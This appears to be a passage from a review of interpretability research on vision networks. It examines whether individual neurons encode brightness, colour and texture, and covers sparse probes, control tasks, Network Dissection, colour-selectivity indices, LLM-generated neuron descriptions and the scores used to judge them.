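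Magri and colleagues caution that such a formula can be inaccurate when the data are not normally distributed. Neuron 598's values are not normally distributed, since they never go below zero. But if brightness is, a correlation of 0.58 implies at least 0.30 bits, and the true figure could be much higher. In the earlier example, a neuron rises with brightness among the brightest 16% of pictures and is zero for the rest. Its correlation is 0.61, for which the formula gives 0.33 bits. Without noise, however, its value gives the exact brightness of those pictures and shows that the others fall outside that range. When brightness is divided into 20 bins covering three standard deviations on either side of the average, the neuron carries about 1 bit, a quarter of the uncertainty about brightness.

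The remaining difference comes from how the two studies chose their neurons. Muratore and colleagues averaged over 250 randomly chosen units, while Dominguez and colleagues reported the best of 4,096. If the brightness correlations of the 4,096 neurons are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.16, the best should reach about 3.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.58, as observed, but the average neuron would carry only about 0.02 bits, less than half a percent of the maximum. A random sample of 250 would miss the best neuron 94% of the time. The spread of 0.16 is an assumption, but the calculation shows that both results could hold even for the same layer.

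The two studies describe different layers of different networks. One used photographs and VGG-16, and the other used artworks and AlexNet. Nobody appears to have published the full distribution of brightness information across the neurons of a late layer, which would show directly whether a few neurons carry far more of it than average.

### Networks with other training goals

VGG-16 learned from category labels, and a network has little need to preserve an object's brightness to classify it. Networks that learn without labels may behave differently. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compared two classifiers (the transformer ViT and the convolutional network ConvNeXt) with two networks trained without labels (DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and iGPT, which learns to predict the next pixel of an image).

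The study measured edge density, colour warmth (red intensity compared with blue) and texture complexity (how much the output of a Sobel filter varies across the picture), but not brightness. For each property, the 100 pictures with the highest values, 100 from the middle and the 100 with the lowest, out of 2,000, formed three groups, making nine in all. The test was how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in a layer shared at least one group with it. Random neighbours would do so 15.2% of the time. In the early layers of all four networks, the share was above 48%. It fell considerably in the late layers of ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT.

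When Mahaut and Baroni looked at the properties separately, they found similar trends, but iGPT's high overall score depended mainly on colour. For edges and texture, iGPT started far below the other networks and narrowly overtook the classifiers in the late layers.

This method compares whole embeddings, not single neurons. A layer can be organised by colour without containing a neuron that encodes colour, because rotating the embeddings mixes the neurons but preserves the similarities between pictures. Conversely, a neuron could track brightness perfectly and still hardly affect which pictures are neighbours if thousands of other neurons varied independently of it.

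Igali and Shamoi (2026) complicate the result for DINOv2 in *Beyond Color Geometry*. They showed eleven vision transformers 330 standard colour samples, as flat patches and as shaded spheres, and measured how well the distances between embeddings matched a model of how people name colours. The match weakened towards the output in DINOv2 and in caption-trained networks such as CLIP. Only the two masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches, kept the match. The two studies used different pictures, measures and sizes of DINOv2, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But neighbours among photographs are not enough evidence to conclude that DINOv2 keeps low-level features in general.

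Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, came closer to measuring brightness. They trained linear probes at four depths to predict the average red, green and blue of each 16-pixel patch from the network's vector for that patch. The luminance Y is a fixed weighted sum of the three colours, so a probe that predicted all three averages exactly would also give the patch's brightness. They fitted the probes on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested them on another 10,000.

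Weng and colleagues compared versions of DINO with and without iBOT, a training goal that DINOv2 also uses. With iBOT, the network must predict the output that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for hidden patches. Adding iBOT improved the prediction of average colour from the last layer in the two smaller network sizes. In the two larger sizes, it worsened last-layer prediction of average colour and all five other properties they tested, including edges and texture. Two networks trained to reconstruct pixels, MAE and SimMIM, scored well on average colour even in deep layers. Weng and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance. They point out that a low score does not show that the information has disappeared, because a non-linear probe might still recover it.

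A probe can also succeed without detecting the attribute itself. For example, it might predict "yellow" because the embedding identifies a banana, regardless of the banana's colour in the picture. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested this by removing the visible colour from pictures of objects. Colour probes became less accurate across several networks, so they had relied at least partly on the visible colour. These probes, too, used whole embeddings, averaged over all patches.

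*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) included average luminance in its analysis of eight layers each of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. However, its layer scores measure how well each layer agrees with human brain activity about a change in luminance, not how much luminance information the layer contains. In the only valid comparison for luminance, agreement was best in the brain's primary visual cortex and tended to be better in shallower layers. This fits the trend in VGG-16 but does not show that the trend holds in other networks.

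The same paper contains a more direct test, though only for final embeddings. Kamitani fitted linear probes for luminance and measured the share of variance they explained in held-out pictures. The share was 0.74 for DreamSim, a network adjusted to match human judgements of similarity. For DINOv2 it was −1.24, meaning the probe did worse than always guessing the average. This is a sign of overfitting rather than missing information. The DINOv2 embedding has 768 values and each probe was trained on only 960 pictures, so it could fit chance patterns that did not recur in the held-out pictures.

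## Predicting attributes from small sets of neurons

A probe on a whole embedding can overfit, and it gives nearly every neuron some weight, so it does not show which ones matter. A sparse probe addresses both problems by setting most of the weights to zero. In principle, it could find a handful of neurons that together predict an attribute well, even if none of them does alone. In the best-known study of this kind, though, the probes selected thousands of values.

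### How a sparse probe selects neurons

Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem (2015), in *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks*, looked for attributes such as "furry" and "blue" in AlexNet. For each attribute, let lᵢ be 1 if picture i has it and 0 if not, and let xᵢ be the list of the network's values for that picture. The probe is the set of weights w that minimises

Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − lᵢ)², subject to Σₖ |wₖ| ≤ μ.

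The first part is the squared error of the predictions. The second limits the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights to μ. Statisticians call this method the lasso.

An example with two uncorrelated neurons shows why limiting the sum of the absolute weights sets some weights to zero. Suppose the neurons would get weights of 0.8 and 0.3 without a limit, and the error grows as (w₁ − 0.8)² + (w₂ − 0.3)². If the limit is 0.5, the error is lowest, at 0.18, when the weights are 0.5 and 0. Weights of 0.4 and 0.1 give an error of 0.20. A limit on the sum of *squared* weights would shrink both weights but leave both above zero.

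The budget does not directly limit the number of neurons. Escorcia and colleagues rescaled each neuron's values so that their squares added up to 1 over the 9,600 pictures, which makes a typical value about 0.01. With μ = 10, the typical size of the predictions is therefore at most 0.1, whether the probe uses one neuron or thousands.

### Twenty-five attributes in AlexNet

The pictures came from ImageNet, with labels for 11 colours, 8 textures and materials, 2 patterns (spotted and striped) and 4 shapes. None of the labels was for brightness. The closest were "black", "gray" and "white", but these described the object, so a black cat on a white sofa counted as black however bright the picture was.

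The group recorded every value in AlexNet's eight layers, about 660,000 per picture. They fitted the probes on three fifths of the pictures, used another fifth to choose μ, and tested on the rest, repeating this for 15 random splits. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a random picture with the attribute gets a higher prediction than a random picture without it, which is 50% for guessing. For comparison, they trained ordinary linear classifiers on each of the top three layers.

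| Attributes | Sparse probe, all layers | fc6 only | fc7 only | fc8 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 90.5% | 88.1% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Textures | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Patterns | 86.7% | 87.6% | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| Shapes | 88.8% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| All 25 | 89.0% | 87.2% | 87.7% | 86.9% |

The sparse probe's small overall advantage comes entirely from colours and textures. For patterns and shapes, fc6 or fc7 alone did better. AlexNet's improvement over older methods was also smallest for colours. On the 20 attributes that an earlier study had predicted from hand-designed features, the score rose from 87.5% to 91.6% for colours and from 63.4% to 86.7% for patterns.

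After adjusting for the size of each layer, the group found that about 61% of the selected values were in the top three layers. The adjustment makes a big difference because these layers contain only about 9,200 of the 660,000 values. By simple count, most of the selected values must have been in the convolutional layers. Textures such as "furry" and "wooden" depended mostly on high layers, while the lower convolutional layers mattered more for colours such as "blue" and "orange".

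Probes for attributes that often occur together, such as "furry" and "brown", also had similar weights. Escorcia and colleagues suggest that the network may encode such groups jointly to save space, but the labels could also explain the similarity. If the furry objects in the collection were exactly the brown ones, the two probes would have the same targets and therefore the same weights, whatever the network.

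### What the selected values say about single neurons

At the smallest budget the group reported, μ = 10, the probes still selected about 3,000 values. Their AUC was only 0.51, barely better than guessing, even though the group scored them on the same pictures it had used to fit them. The group calls this score "quite high", so 0.51 may be a misprint. The score levelled off only at μ = 200, where the probes used about 1.2% of the network, or roughly 7,900 values. Near-perfect predictions at that point are not surprising, because with 660,000 values to choose from and only 9,600 pictures, a probe with a large enough budget could probably fit random labels as well. The held-out scores in the table are better evidence, but they do not show that a few neurons are enough.

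The 3,000 values may not correspond to 3,000 neurons, because the study counted each position in a channel separately. AlexNet's first layer has 96 channels with 55 × 55 positions each, or 290,400 values. A probe that averaged one of these channels over the picture would use 3,025 of them. If a whole channel counts as one neuron, AlexNet has only about 10,600 neurons, and the published figures do not show how many of these it took to predict each attribute.

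A neuron with a weight of zero may still encode the attribute. If two neurons always have the same value, the probe can split its weight between them in any way without changing the predictions or the training objective. If their values are only very similar, as those of neighbouring positions in a channel often are, chance differences in the sample can determine which neuron the probe selects. Counting how often the probe selects each neuron across the 15 splits could show whether this happens, but the paper reports only the average scores.

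A selected neuron may also not respond to the attribute. For example, if one neuron responds equally to yellow and to stripes, and another only to stripes, subtracting the second from the first leaves a measure of yellow. A probe for yellow would therefore give weight to the second neuron, even though it does not respond to yellow.

### Switching off the selected neurons

Escorcia and colleagues also tested whether AlexNet needs these values to recognise objects. They set to zero every value that any of the 25 probes had selected, and measured how often the correct category was among the network's top five guesses. As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen values in each layer to zero, and averaged the results over ten random selections. Accuracy fell steeply in both tests, but removing the selected values lowered it further, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

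This is better evidence than a probe's score that the network uses these values, but the set removed was very large. At μ = 100, the 25 probes together had selected about 20% of all the values in the network and more than 80% of those in fc6 and fc7. The loss could come from any part of that set, so it does not show that AlexNet uses a particular neuron, or even a particular attribute. The random set may also have been too weak a control, because it can easily include values that are zero for nearly every picture. Removing such values does almost nothing, and a probe is unlikely to select them. Matching the two sets on how active they are would have been a fairer comparison.

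The group then removed the values for a few related attributes at a time and looked at the effect on each category. Removing the values for "black", "brown" and "furry" worsened the results most for categories such as gazelle and Irish setter, and slightly improved them for bathtub and chain. Removing the values for four bright colours worsened the results for butternut squash, pomegranate and banana.

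This pattern fits the idea that AlexNet recognises a banana partly by its colour, but a simpler explanation may be that setting the selected values to zero removed the banana score itself. The top layer, fc8, contains the category scores, and it had the highest share of selected values of any layer. A probe for "yellow" could well give weight to the banana score, because pictures with a high banana score usually contain something yellow. Setting that score to zero would stop the network from answering "banana" whether or not it uses colour. The paper does not say whether fc8 was left intact. The random control also removes category scores, so this problem affects the results for particular categories more than the overall comparison.

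### Searching for one neuron per attribute

A year earlier, Ozeki and Okatani, in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks in Terms of Category-level Attributes* (2014), had searched directly for single neurons that encode attributes. They used pictures of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, such as "stripes" and "smart". For each attribute, they compared the histogram of each neuron's pre-ReLU values for pictures with the attribute to its histogram for pictures without it, across the 4,096 neurons of fc7 in a network like AlexNet. They kept the neuron whose two histograms overlapped least. The overlap, s, ranges from 0 (perfect separation) to 1 (no separation). If half the pictures have the attribute, the best guess from the neuron's value is right with probability 1 − s/2.

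| Attribute | Overlap of the best neuron | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.363 | 82% |
| Blue | 0.386 | 81% |
| Furry | 0.501 | 75% |
| White | 0.675 | 66% |
| Smart | 0.752 | 62% |
| Gray | 0.767 | 62% |
| Black | 0.774 | 61% |

Ozeki and Okatani concluded that single neurons can predict some visual attributes but not non-visual ones. Their best example is the neuron for "stripes", which responded most strongly to pictures of zebras, tigers, raccoons and skunks, animals with little else in common. The neuron for "hands", by contrast, seemed to detect primates, the only animals labeled as having hands.

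The exceptions are relevant to brightness, because "black" ranked last of all 85 attributes and "gray" second to last. The probable cause is that each label applies to a whole species, so every sheep is labeled black because some sheep are. Combining neurons did not solve the problem. A classifier that used all of fc7 got only 59% right for "black" on ten new species, compared with 88% for "stripes".

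Labelling by species also makes chance matches more likely, because the roughly 30,000 pictures have only 50 independent labels per attribute. By the same calculation as for the paintings, if one averaged each neuron's activations over each species, the best of 4,096 unrelated neurons would reach a correlation of about 3.6/√49 ≈ 0.5 with the labels. Non-visual attributes such as "smart" show roughly how well such a search does when the pictures contain little sign of the attribute, and it does far better for "stripes" and "blue" than for "smart".

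Ozeki and Okatani repeated the search in lower layers, using each channel's maximum. "Blue" was already easy to predict in the lowest layers, and no attribute became harder to predict in higher layers. This is compatible with the loss of brightness information in VGG-16, which concerned the average unit rather than the best one. The higher layers also have far more neurons to search, with 4,096 in fc7 compared with 96 in the first layer.

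Vittayakorn, Umeda and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations*, used words people had written about pictures. One of their two collections contained 173,175 items of clothing from the online marketplace Etsy, with the 250 most frequent adjectives from their titles and descriptions. For each word and neuron, they measured how much the distribution of the neuron's values differed between items with and without the word. "Orange", "colorful", "vibrant" and "bright" showed the largest differences in the first layer, and words such as "sleeve" did in fc7. "Bright" here probably means vivid colour more often than high luminance, given the words that appear beside it.

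A classifier using only the 100 neurons with the largest differences agreed slightly better with people's judgements of how visual a word is (correlation 0.76) than one using all 9,568 neurons (0.74). The group also combined neurons to locate an attribute within a picture, and the results improved as they added more neurons. They concluded that visual attributes correspond to combinations of neurons rather than to a pattern that one neuron detects.

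### Whether the probe has learned the attribute itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised an objection to probing language models that also applies to all these studies. If a layer preserves all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned rather than how the network organises its information.

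The problem is extreme for brightness because average luminance is a weighted sum of pixel values, so a linear probe on the raw pixels can predict it perfectly without a network.

Hewitt and Liang address this with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success is much weaker evidence about what the network encodes. They call the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity, which is different from a neuron's selectivity for an attribute. A version for pictures could give each object category a random "colour", so that all bananas count as blue, for example. Random labels for individual pictures would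 not work as well, because no probe could predict them for new pictures.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats a large gap between a probe's accuracy on a property and its accuracy on a control task as a sign that the network encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on this. In its experiments, replacing a trained language model with a random one substantially reduced accuracy on the control task. The control score therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not isolate the network's contribution.

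Another check is to probe an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights identified colour perfectly, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. Training the network to classify one of these properties made that property easier to predict, unless accuracy was already perfect. It made the other two harder to predict, though accuracy stayed above chance. A successful colour probe is therefore no evidence that a network learned to encode colour during training. For texture, an improvement over the untrained network would be more informative.

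A probe can also often predict an object's colour by recognising the object instead of the colour. The probes in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* predicted an object's typical colour, one of ten, for kinds of object that were not in their training set. With DINOv2, they were right for 77.0% of objects in colour pictures and 48.6% in greyscale. Always guessing the most common colour would give 14%. Evening out the distribution of grey levels in each picture lowered the greyscale score to 43.8%, so brightness probably provided some of the clues. CLIP reached 41.5% under the same conditions. Most of the remaining accuracy probably comes from recognising the kind of object in the picture.

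Probes seem less able to use the same shortcut for brightness. Kamitani also fitted probes to CLIP's embeddings of written *captions*, which can reveal what a picture shows but seldom how bright it is. These probes explained 21% to 26% of the variance in two measures of hue, but none in average luminance. DreamSim's successful luminance probe must therefore have used more than the kind of content that captions describe. With 1,200 pictures and 512 values per caption embedding, overfitting may have lowered the caption scores somewhat.

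Recent probes of CLIP and DINO models mostly use whole embeddings. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), for example, reports that linear probes on CLIP's image embeddings matched attributes to the right objects with 0.96 accuracy. This result does not show whether the information is in one neuron or spread over hundreds.

To test whether a few neurons encode an attribute, one can limit the number of neurons a probe uses and plot its accuracy against that number. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used such probes on language models, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that probes limited to one neuron have identified individual neurons with a single meaning. If one neuron predicts brightness in new pictures almost as well as the whole layer, it is reasonable to call it a brightness neuron. If accuracy keeps rising up to several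 hundred neurons, the information is spread out. The attribute studies cover only parts of this curve. Ozeki and Okatani tested one neuron and all of fc7, Vittayakorn and colleagues tested 100 neurons and nearly all of the network, and Escorcia and colleagues published a curve that starts at about 3,000 values.

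## Labelling units by colour and texture

A labelling method starts from a neuron and searches a list of words for the one that fits it best, whereas the studies covered so far started from an attribute and searched for neurons that follow it. The list can include objects as well as colours, so a neuron that responds to snow may get the label "snow" even if its activation also correlates with brightness. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, which labels the units (channels) of convolutional layers.

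### How Network Dissection chooses a label

The method needs pictures with labels for individual pixels. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 different labels. These include 47 textures, such as "chequered" and "polka-dotted", and 11 colour names: black, blue, brown, green, grey, orange, pink, purple, red, white and yellow. Most object labels follow the object's outline, while a texture label applies to a whole picture. A program gave every pixel a colour name, using a model of how people name colours. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

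For each unit, the method has five steps:

1. Run all the Broden pictures through the network and record the unit's value at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all these positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's grid of values to the size of the labelled picture, filling the gaps by interpolation, and mark the pixels where the result reaches the threshold.
4. For each label, count the pixels that have both the mark and the label, and divide by the number that have at least one of them.
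5. Give the unit the label with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score in step 4 is called intersection over union, or IoU. It is the same score as in the "pet" example, but computed by counting pixels instead of pictures across the whole collection.

Suppose the collection is a single picture of 100 pixels, 12 of them red, and the unit marks 8 pixels, 5 of them red. The union is 12 + 8 − 5 = 15 pixels, so the IoU for "red" is 5/15 ≈ 0.33. If only one of the 8 marked pixels were red, the IoU would be 1/19 ≈ 0.05, which is still above the cut-off. A label can therefore pass even if it is wrong for most of the area the unit marks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the paper, reports much higher scores, above 0.25, for some units that detect buses and aeroplanes.

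For very common labels, the same cut-off is too strict. A unit marks about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a label covers a larger share c of them, the IoU is at most 0.005/c, even when every marked pixel has the label. This maximum is below 0.04 when c is above 12.5%. The eleven colour names divide up all the pixels, so each covers 9% on average, and the most common ones could easily cover more than 12.5%. In that case, a unit that marked only pixels of one of those colours would get no colour label.

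When Zhou and colleagues let units mark up to 4% of positions instead of 0.5%, more units got colour and texture labels. With the strict threshold, one unit was labelled a detector for paintings and another for horses, but with a loose threshold the best label for both was "brown". The label therefore describes only a unit's strongest activations, and the unit can follow a colour over the rest of its range.

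### Colour and texture units in AlexNet

The group checked the labels by comparing them with people's descriptions. In an earlier study, people had described what the image patches that most activate each AlexNet unit had in common. A unit counted as interpretable if other raters confirmed its description. The group then showed raters 15 such patches for each interpretable unit, with either the human description or Network Dissection's label, and asked whether the phrase fitted most of them. The raters did not know which phrases came from people.

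| Layer | All units | Colour units | Texture units | Labels accepted for colour units | Labels accepted for texture units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 36 | 19 | 44% | 26% |
| conv2 | 256 | 45 | 53 | 53% | 58% |
| conv3 | 384 | 44 | 64 | 55% | 42% |
| conv4 | 384 | 19 | 72 | 42% | 54% |
| conv5 | 256 | 12 | 23 | 67% | 39% |

Colour units make up 38% of conv1 but 5% of conv5. Texture units make up about a fifth of each layer up to conv4, then fall to 9% in conv5. Most of the interpretable units in conv5 detect objects.

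These numbers come from an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million pictures of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The study of paintings used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, so that network's counts may differ. Zhou and colleagues found that training on scenes produces more object detectors than training on ImageNet.

The counts also include only units that people could describe, whether or not those units passed the 0.04 cut-off. In conv3, people could describe 247 of the 384 units, but a results page by the group's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, lists only 101 above the cut-off. In conv5, people described 12 units by colour, but the project page by Bau and colleagues mentions only one colour among the labels. The limit on common labels may explain some of this difference.

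Raters accepted Network Dissection's label for only 9 of the 23 texture units in conv5 (39%), but they accepted the human description for 96% of the same units. This suggests that the units responded to something people could name, but the method often gave the wrong label. In conv1, raters accepted its labels for 37% of all interpretable units. Bau and colleagues attributed this to Broden having too few words for simple patterns.

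In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in another network. They sorted the 1,056 units in its first five layers by hand, using the pictures that activate each unit and its connections to the neighbouring layers. Network Dissection had weakly matched many apparent curve and boundary detectors in the fifth layer to objects that such an early layer is unlikely to recognise. For example, it had given the label "cat" to a unit that seems to detect whiskers pointing left.

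An object label can also hide a response to colour. Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on scenes and tracked how the labels of its 256 conv5 units changed. One unit began as a detector for white dogs, then best matched the labels "white" and "crystalline", and ended as a detector for waterfalls. It may have responded to white patches throughout. Of the 117 units whose labels changed, 18 kept a preference for similar colours and 31 for similar textures.

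Zhou and colleagues also labelled the units of a network trained to add colour to grey photographs. Almost none matched a colour, and textures dominated. They take this as a sign that units come to represent what the training task requires, but the network also never received any colour to detect. It did receive brightness, which often distinguishes black from white. If its last convolutional layer had many units that follow brightness, some of them might have been labelled "black" or "white". The near absence of colour units therefore suggests that few units in that layer followed brightness, but the evidence is weak because those two labels may be too common to pass the cut-off.

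### An index of colour selectivity

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, avoided the problem of missing words by giving each neuron a number for how much it depends on colour, instead of a word. For each neuron, they took up to 100 image patches that activate it most and averaged them into one small picture, giving more weight to patches with higher activation. The average is red where the patches are all red, and greyish where their colours differ.

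They then plotted the pixels of the average picture in a space with one axis for intensity and two for colour, roughly red–green and blue–yellow. The index uses the direction v in which the pixels vary most, and the direction b of the intensity axis:

α = (1/90°) × arccos[(b · v) / (|b| |v|)].

The index is the angle between the two directions divided by 90°. It is 0 if the pixels differ only in intensity and 1 if they differ only in colour. If they vary equally along the intensity and red–green axes, the angle is 45° and the index is 0.5.

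Rafegas and colleagues applied the index to VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers that was trained on ImageNet. About 40% of the neurons in the first layer were selective for colour, 30% in the second, and around 20% in the deeper layers. The first-layer figure is close to the 38% for AlexNet, but the deeper layers of AlexNet have far fewer colour units. The networks, training pictures and counting methods all differ. A description or label puts each unit into one category, so a unit for red mushrooms would count as an object detector. Under the index, it counts as colour selective, and Rafegas and colleagues found such a neuron in the fourth layer of VGG-M.

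Converting ImageNet pictures to grey raised VGG-M's error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%, so VGG-M clearly relies on colour. It had never trained on grey pictures, however, and a network that had would probably lose less accuracy. VGG-M still classified almost half of the grey pictures correctly, using only patterns of light and dark.

### What happens to a brightness neuron

A neuron that responds only to brightness would get a colour index of zero. The patches that activate it most would be bright but of many colours, so their average would be nearly grey and any remaining variation would lie along the intensity axis. A black-and-white edge detector would also score zero, and so might a neuron whose patches have nothing in common. The 60% of first-layer neurons in VGG-M that are not selective for colour could therefore include many brightness neurons or none.

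*A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures* (Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues, 2023) compares networks using another index from Rafegas and Vanrell. To compute it, one adds up a neuron's responses to the pictures that activate it most, adds up its responses to grey versions of those pictures, divides the grey total by the colour total, and subtracts the result from 1. If the totals are 80 in colour and 20 in grey, the index is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. A brightness neuron again scores zero, because a grey version with the same luminance leaves its response unchanged. The same design could measure brightness if one kept the colours, gave all the pictures the same average luminance, and measured how far the response falls.

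In Network Dissection, the labels closest to brightness are "white", "grey" and "black". A unit that followed luminance perfectly would mark the brightest 0.5% of positions, and most of those pixels would presumably be white. If white covers 10% of Broden, the unit's IoU with "white" could reach 0.05, and it might get that label. If white covers 15%, the IoU could reach only 0.033, so the unit would get no colour label. A rarer object that is often very bright, such as a lamp, could also score higher than "white".

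The label "white" would not distinguish a unit that responds only to white from one whose response rises steadily from black through grey to white, because both would mark the same pixels. A neuron for black and white may also have little to do with brightness. Olah and colleagues found "black and white" detectors in InceptionV1 whose large weights are almost all negative connections from colour detectors. These units respond to the absence of colour, so a grey patch can activate them whether it is light or dark. Olah and colleagues also describe units for brightness gradients, which respond to a change from dark to light across a patch rather than to its average brightness.

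Network Dissection cannot label the neuron from the study of paintings. The method compares where a unit is active in an image with where a label applies, but an fc6 neuron has only one value for the whole image. This restriction does not apply to the 2,048 values that CuratorNet takes from ResNet50, because each is the average of one convolutional channel's map.

### Descriptions written by language models

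Newer methods can describe neurons that have no map, and they don't need a fixed list of words. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose descriptions and an image generator to make pictures that test them. It needs only the neuron's value for each picture, so it would work for fc6.

LINE starts with the 1,000 ImageNet category names and keeps the five whose real photographs activate the neuron most, plus five random ones. The image generator makes five pictures for each name, and the name's score is the neuron's average value over them. From the names and scores, the language model proposes a new description that might score higher. LINE scores it the same way, adds it to the list, and repeats the cycle ten times. At the end, the language model also summarises the three best descriptions in one phrase. LINE returns the description with the highest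 score.

For one neuron, the list began with names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model then proposed "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more than any of them. On average, the most activating description was a new one for a quarter of the neurons and an ImageNet category for the rest. The process takes around 500 seconds per neuron, most of it spent generating pictures. At that speed, describing all 4,096 neurons of fc6 would take about 24 days on one processor, whereas computing their correlations with brightness takes minutes.

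Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE may sometimes do worse than other methods on early layers, where neurons respond mainly to colours and textures. LINE starts from a list of objects, and a language model proposes new labels based on those that score well. For a neuron that responds to fine diagonal stripes, the top-scoring objects might be "zebra" and "tiger", and the model would have to identify stripes as the feature they share. To encourage this, the model's instructions include an example in which ladybirds, dice and dalmatians lead to "polka dots". In their comparison, LINE still had the best average score on early layers, though on a measure with known faults.

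LINE has a more basic problem with brightness, because it averages over differences in lighting. Its instruction to the image generator includes a randomly chosen camera angle and type of lighting (cinematic, natural or studio), so pictures of the same thing can differ in brightness. A brightness neuron would respond strongly to most things that are bright in photographs, and LINE might describe it as "igloo" or "snowfield". Zaigrajew and colleagues tested some descriptions by using an image editor to remove the object from real photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the matching neuron's activity close to zero. But removing snow from a picture also makes it darker, so this test would not distinguish a snow neuron from a brightness neuron.

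Comparing pictures that activate a neuron with pictures that don't might help in labelling it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether models write better labels for ResNet channels and sparse autoencoder features when they also receive contrasting examples. For a brightness neuron, the useful contrast would be the same scene in dimmer light, but an ordinary collection of photographs contains few such pairs.

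### Which scores can be trusted

A description is only as reliable as the score used to select or evaluate it. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores with two checks. They started with a correct label for a neuron, such as "dog", and a record of which inputs have that label. In the first check, they removed the label from a random half of those inputs to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the second, they added it to random inputs until twice as many had it, to imitate a description that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases, and they required it to fall by a small minimum amount for more than 90% of neurons, both real and simulated. The table gives the results for real neurons from vision and language models.

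| Score | Falls when half the labels are missing | Falls when there are twice as many labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
| AUC, as used for LINE | 52.8% | 99.99% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
| Correlation on a top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |

The only other scores that passed were cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve. The last two, like IoU, penalise labels that are too broad or too narrow.

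Recall is the share of strongly activating inputs that have the label. Because it is computed only from those inputs, it cannot show that a description is too broad. Network Dissection's human check has the same weakness, since raters saw only the patches that activate a unit most. The counts of colour and texture units depend on the same kind of patches, so some of those units may be less general than their descriptions. The IoU that Network Dissection uses to choose labels does not have this problem.

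For LINE, AUC is the probability that a generated picture of the described thing activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. Missing labels barely lower the AUC when the neuron is seldom active. Suppose a neuron is active for 10 of 10,000 pictures and the correct label covers exactly those ten, so the AUC is 1. If five of them lose the label, the other five still rank above all 9,990 inactive pictures and, on average, half of the five unlabelled active ones. The AUC falls only to 9,992.5/9,995 = 0.99975, while the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 because the label now misses half of the pictures that activate the neuron.

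Oikarinen and colleagues point out that any evaluation that relies on generated pictures has a similar limitation. Researchers know from the prompt what the generated pictures show, but nobody has checked whether some of the random photographs show the same thing. Such an evaluation tends to favour descriptions that are too specific.

Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that their two main scores, AUC and mean activation difference, do not pass all the checks, so they added a correlation test. They used a separate model to rate how well each photograph in a large collection matches the description, then correlated these ratings with the neuron's values. They ran this test only on late layers, so the results for early layers rely on AUC alone.

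| Method | Average AUC | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE comes first on both scores, but the correlations are tiny, so an AUC of 0.95 can make a description seem far more complete than it is. A correlation of 0.047 accounts for about 0.2% of a neuron's variation, whereas the brightness of paintings accounts for 34% of neuron 598's. The comparison favours brightness, because neuron 598 was the best of 4,096 and the correlations here are averages over randomly chosen neurons. A description of a rare object also can't account for how a neuron's values vary among the many pictures without that object. Combining three of LINE's descriptions raised the average correlation to 0.072, which suggests that many neurons respond to more than one thing.

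Correlation also did best when Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer. The study of paintings therefore used a sound measure, if its coefficient was Pearson's, and applied it to the whole collection instead of only the pictures that activated a unit most strongly. Passing both checks does not rule out confounding. They change labels at random, so they cannot show whether a score distinguishes brightness from something that usually comes with it, such as a pale background.

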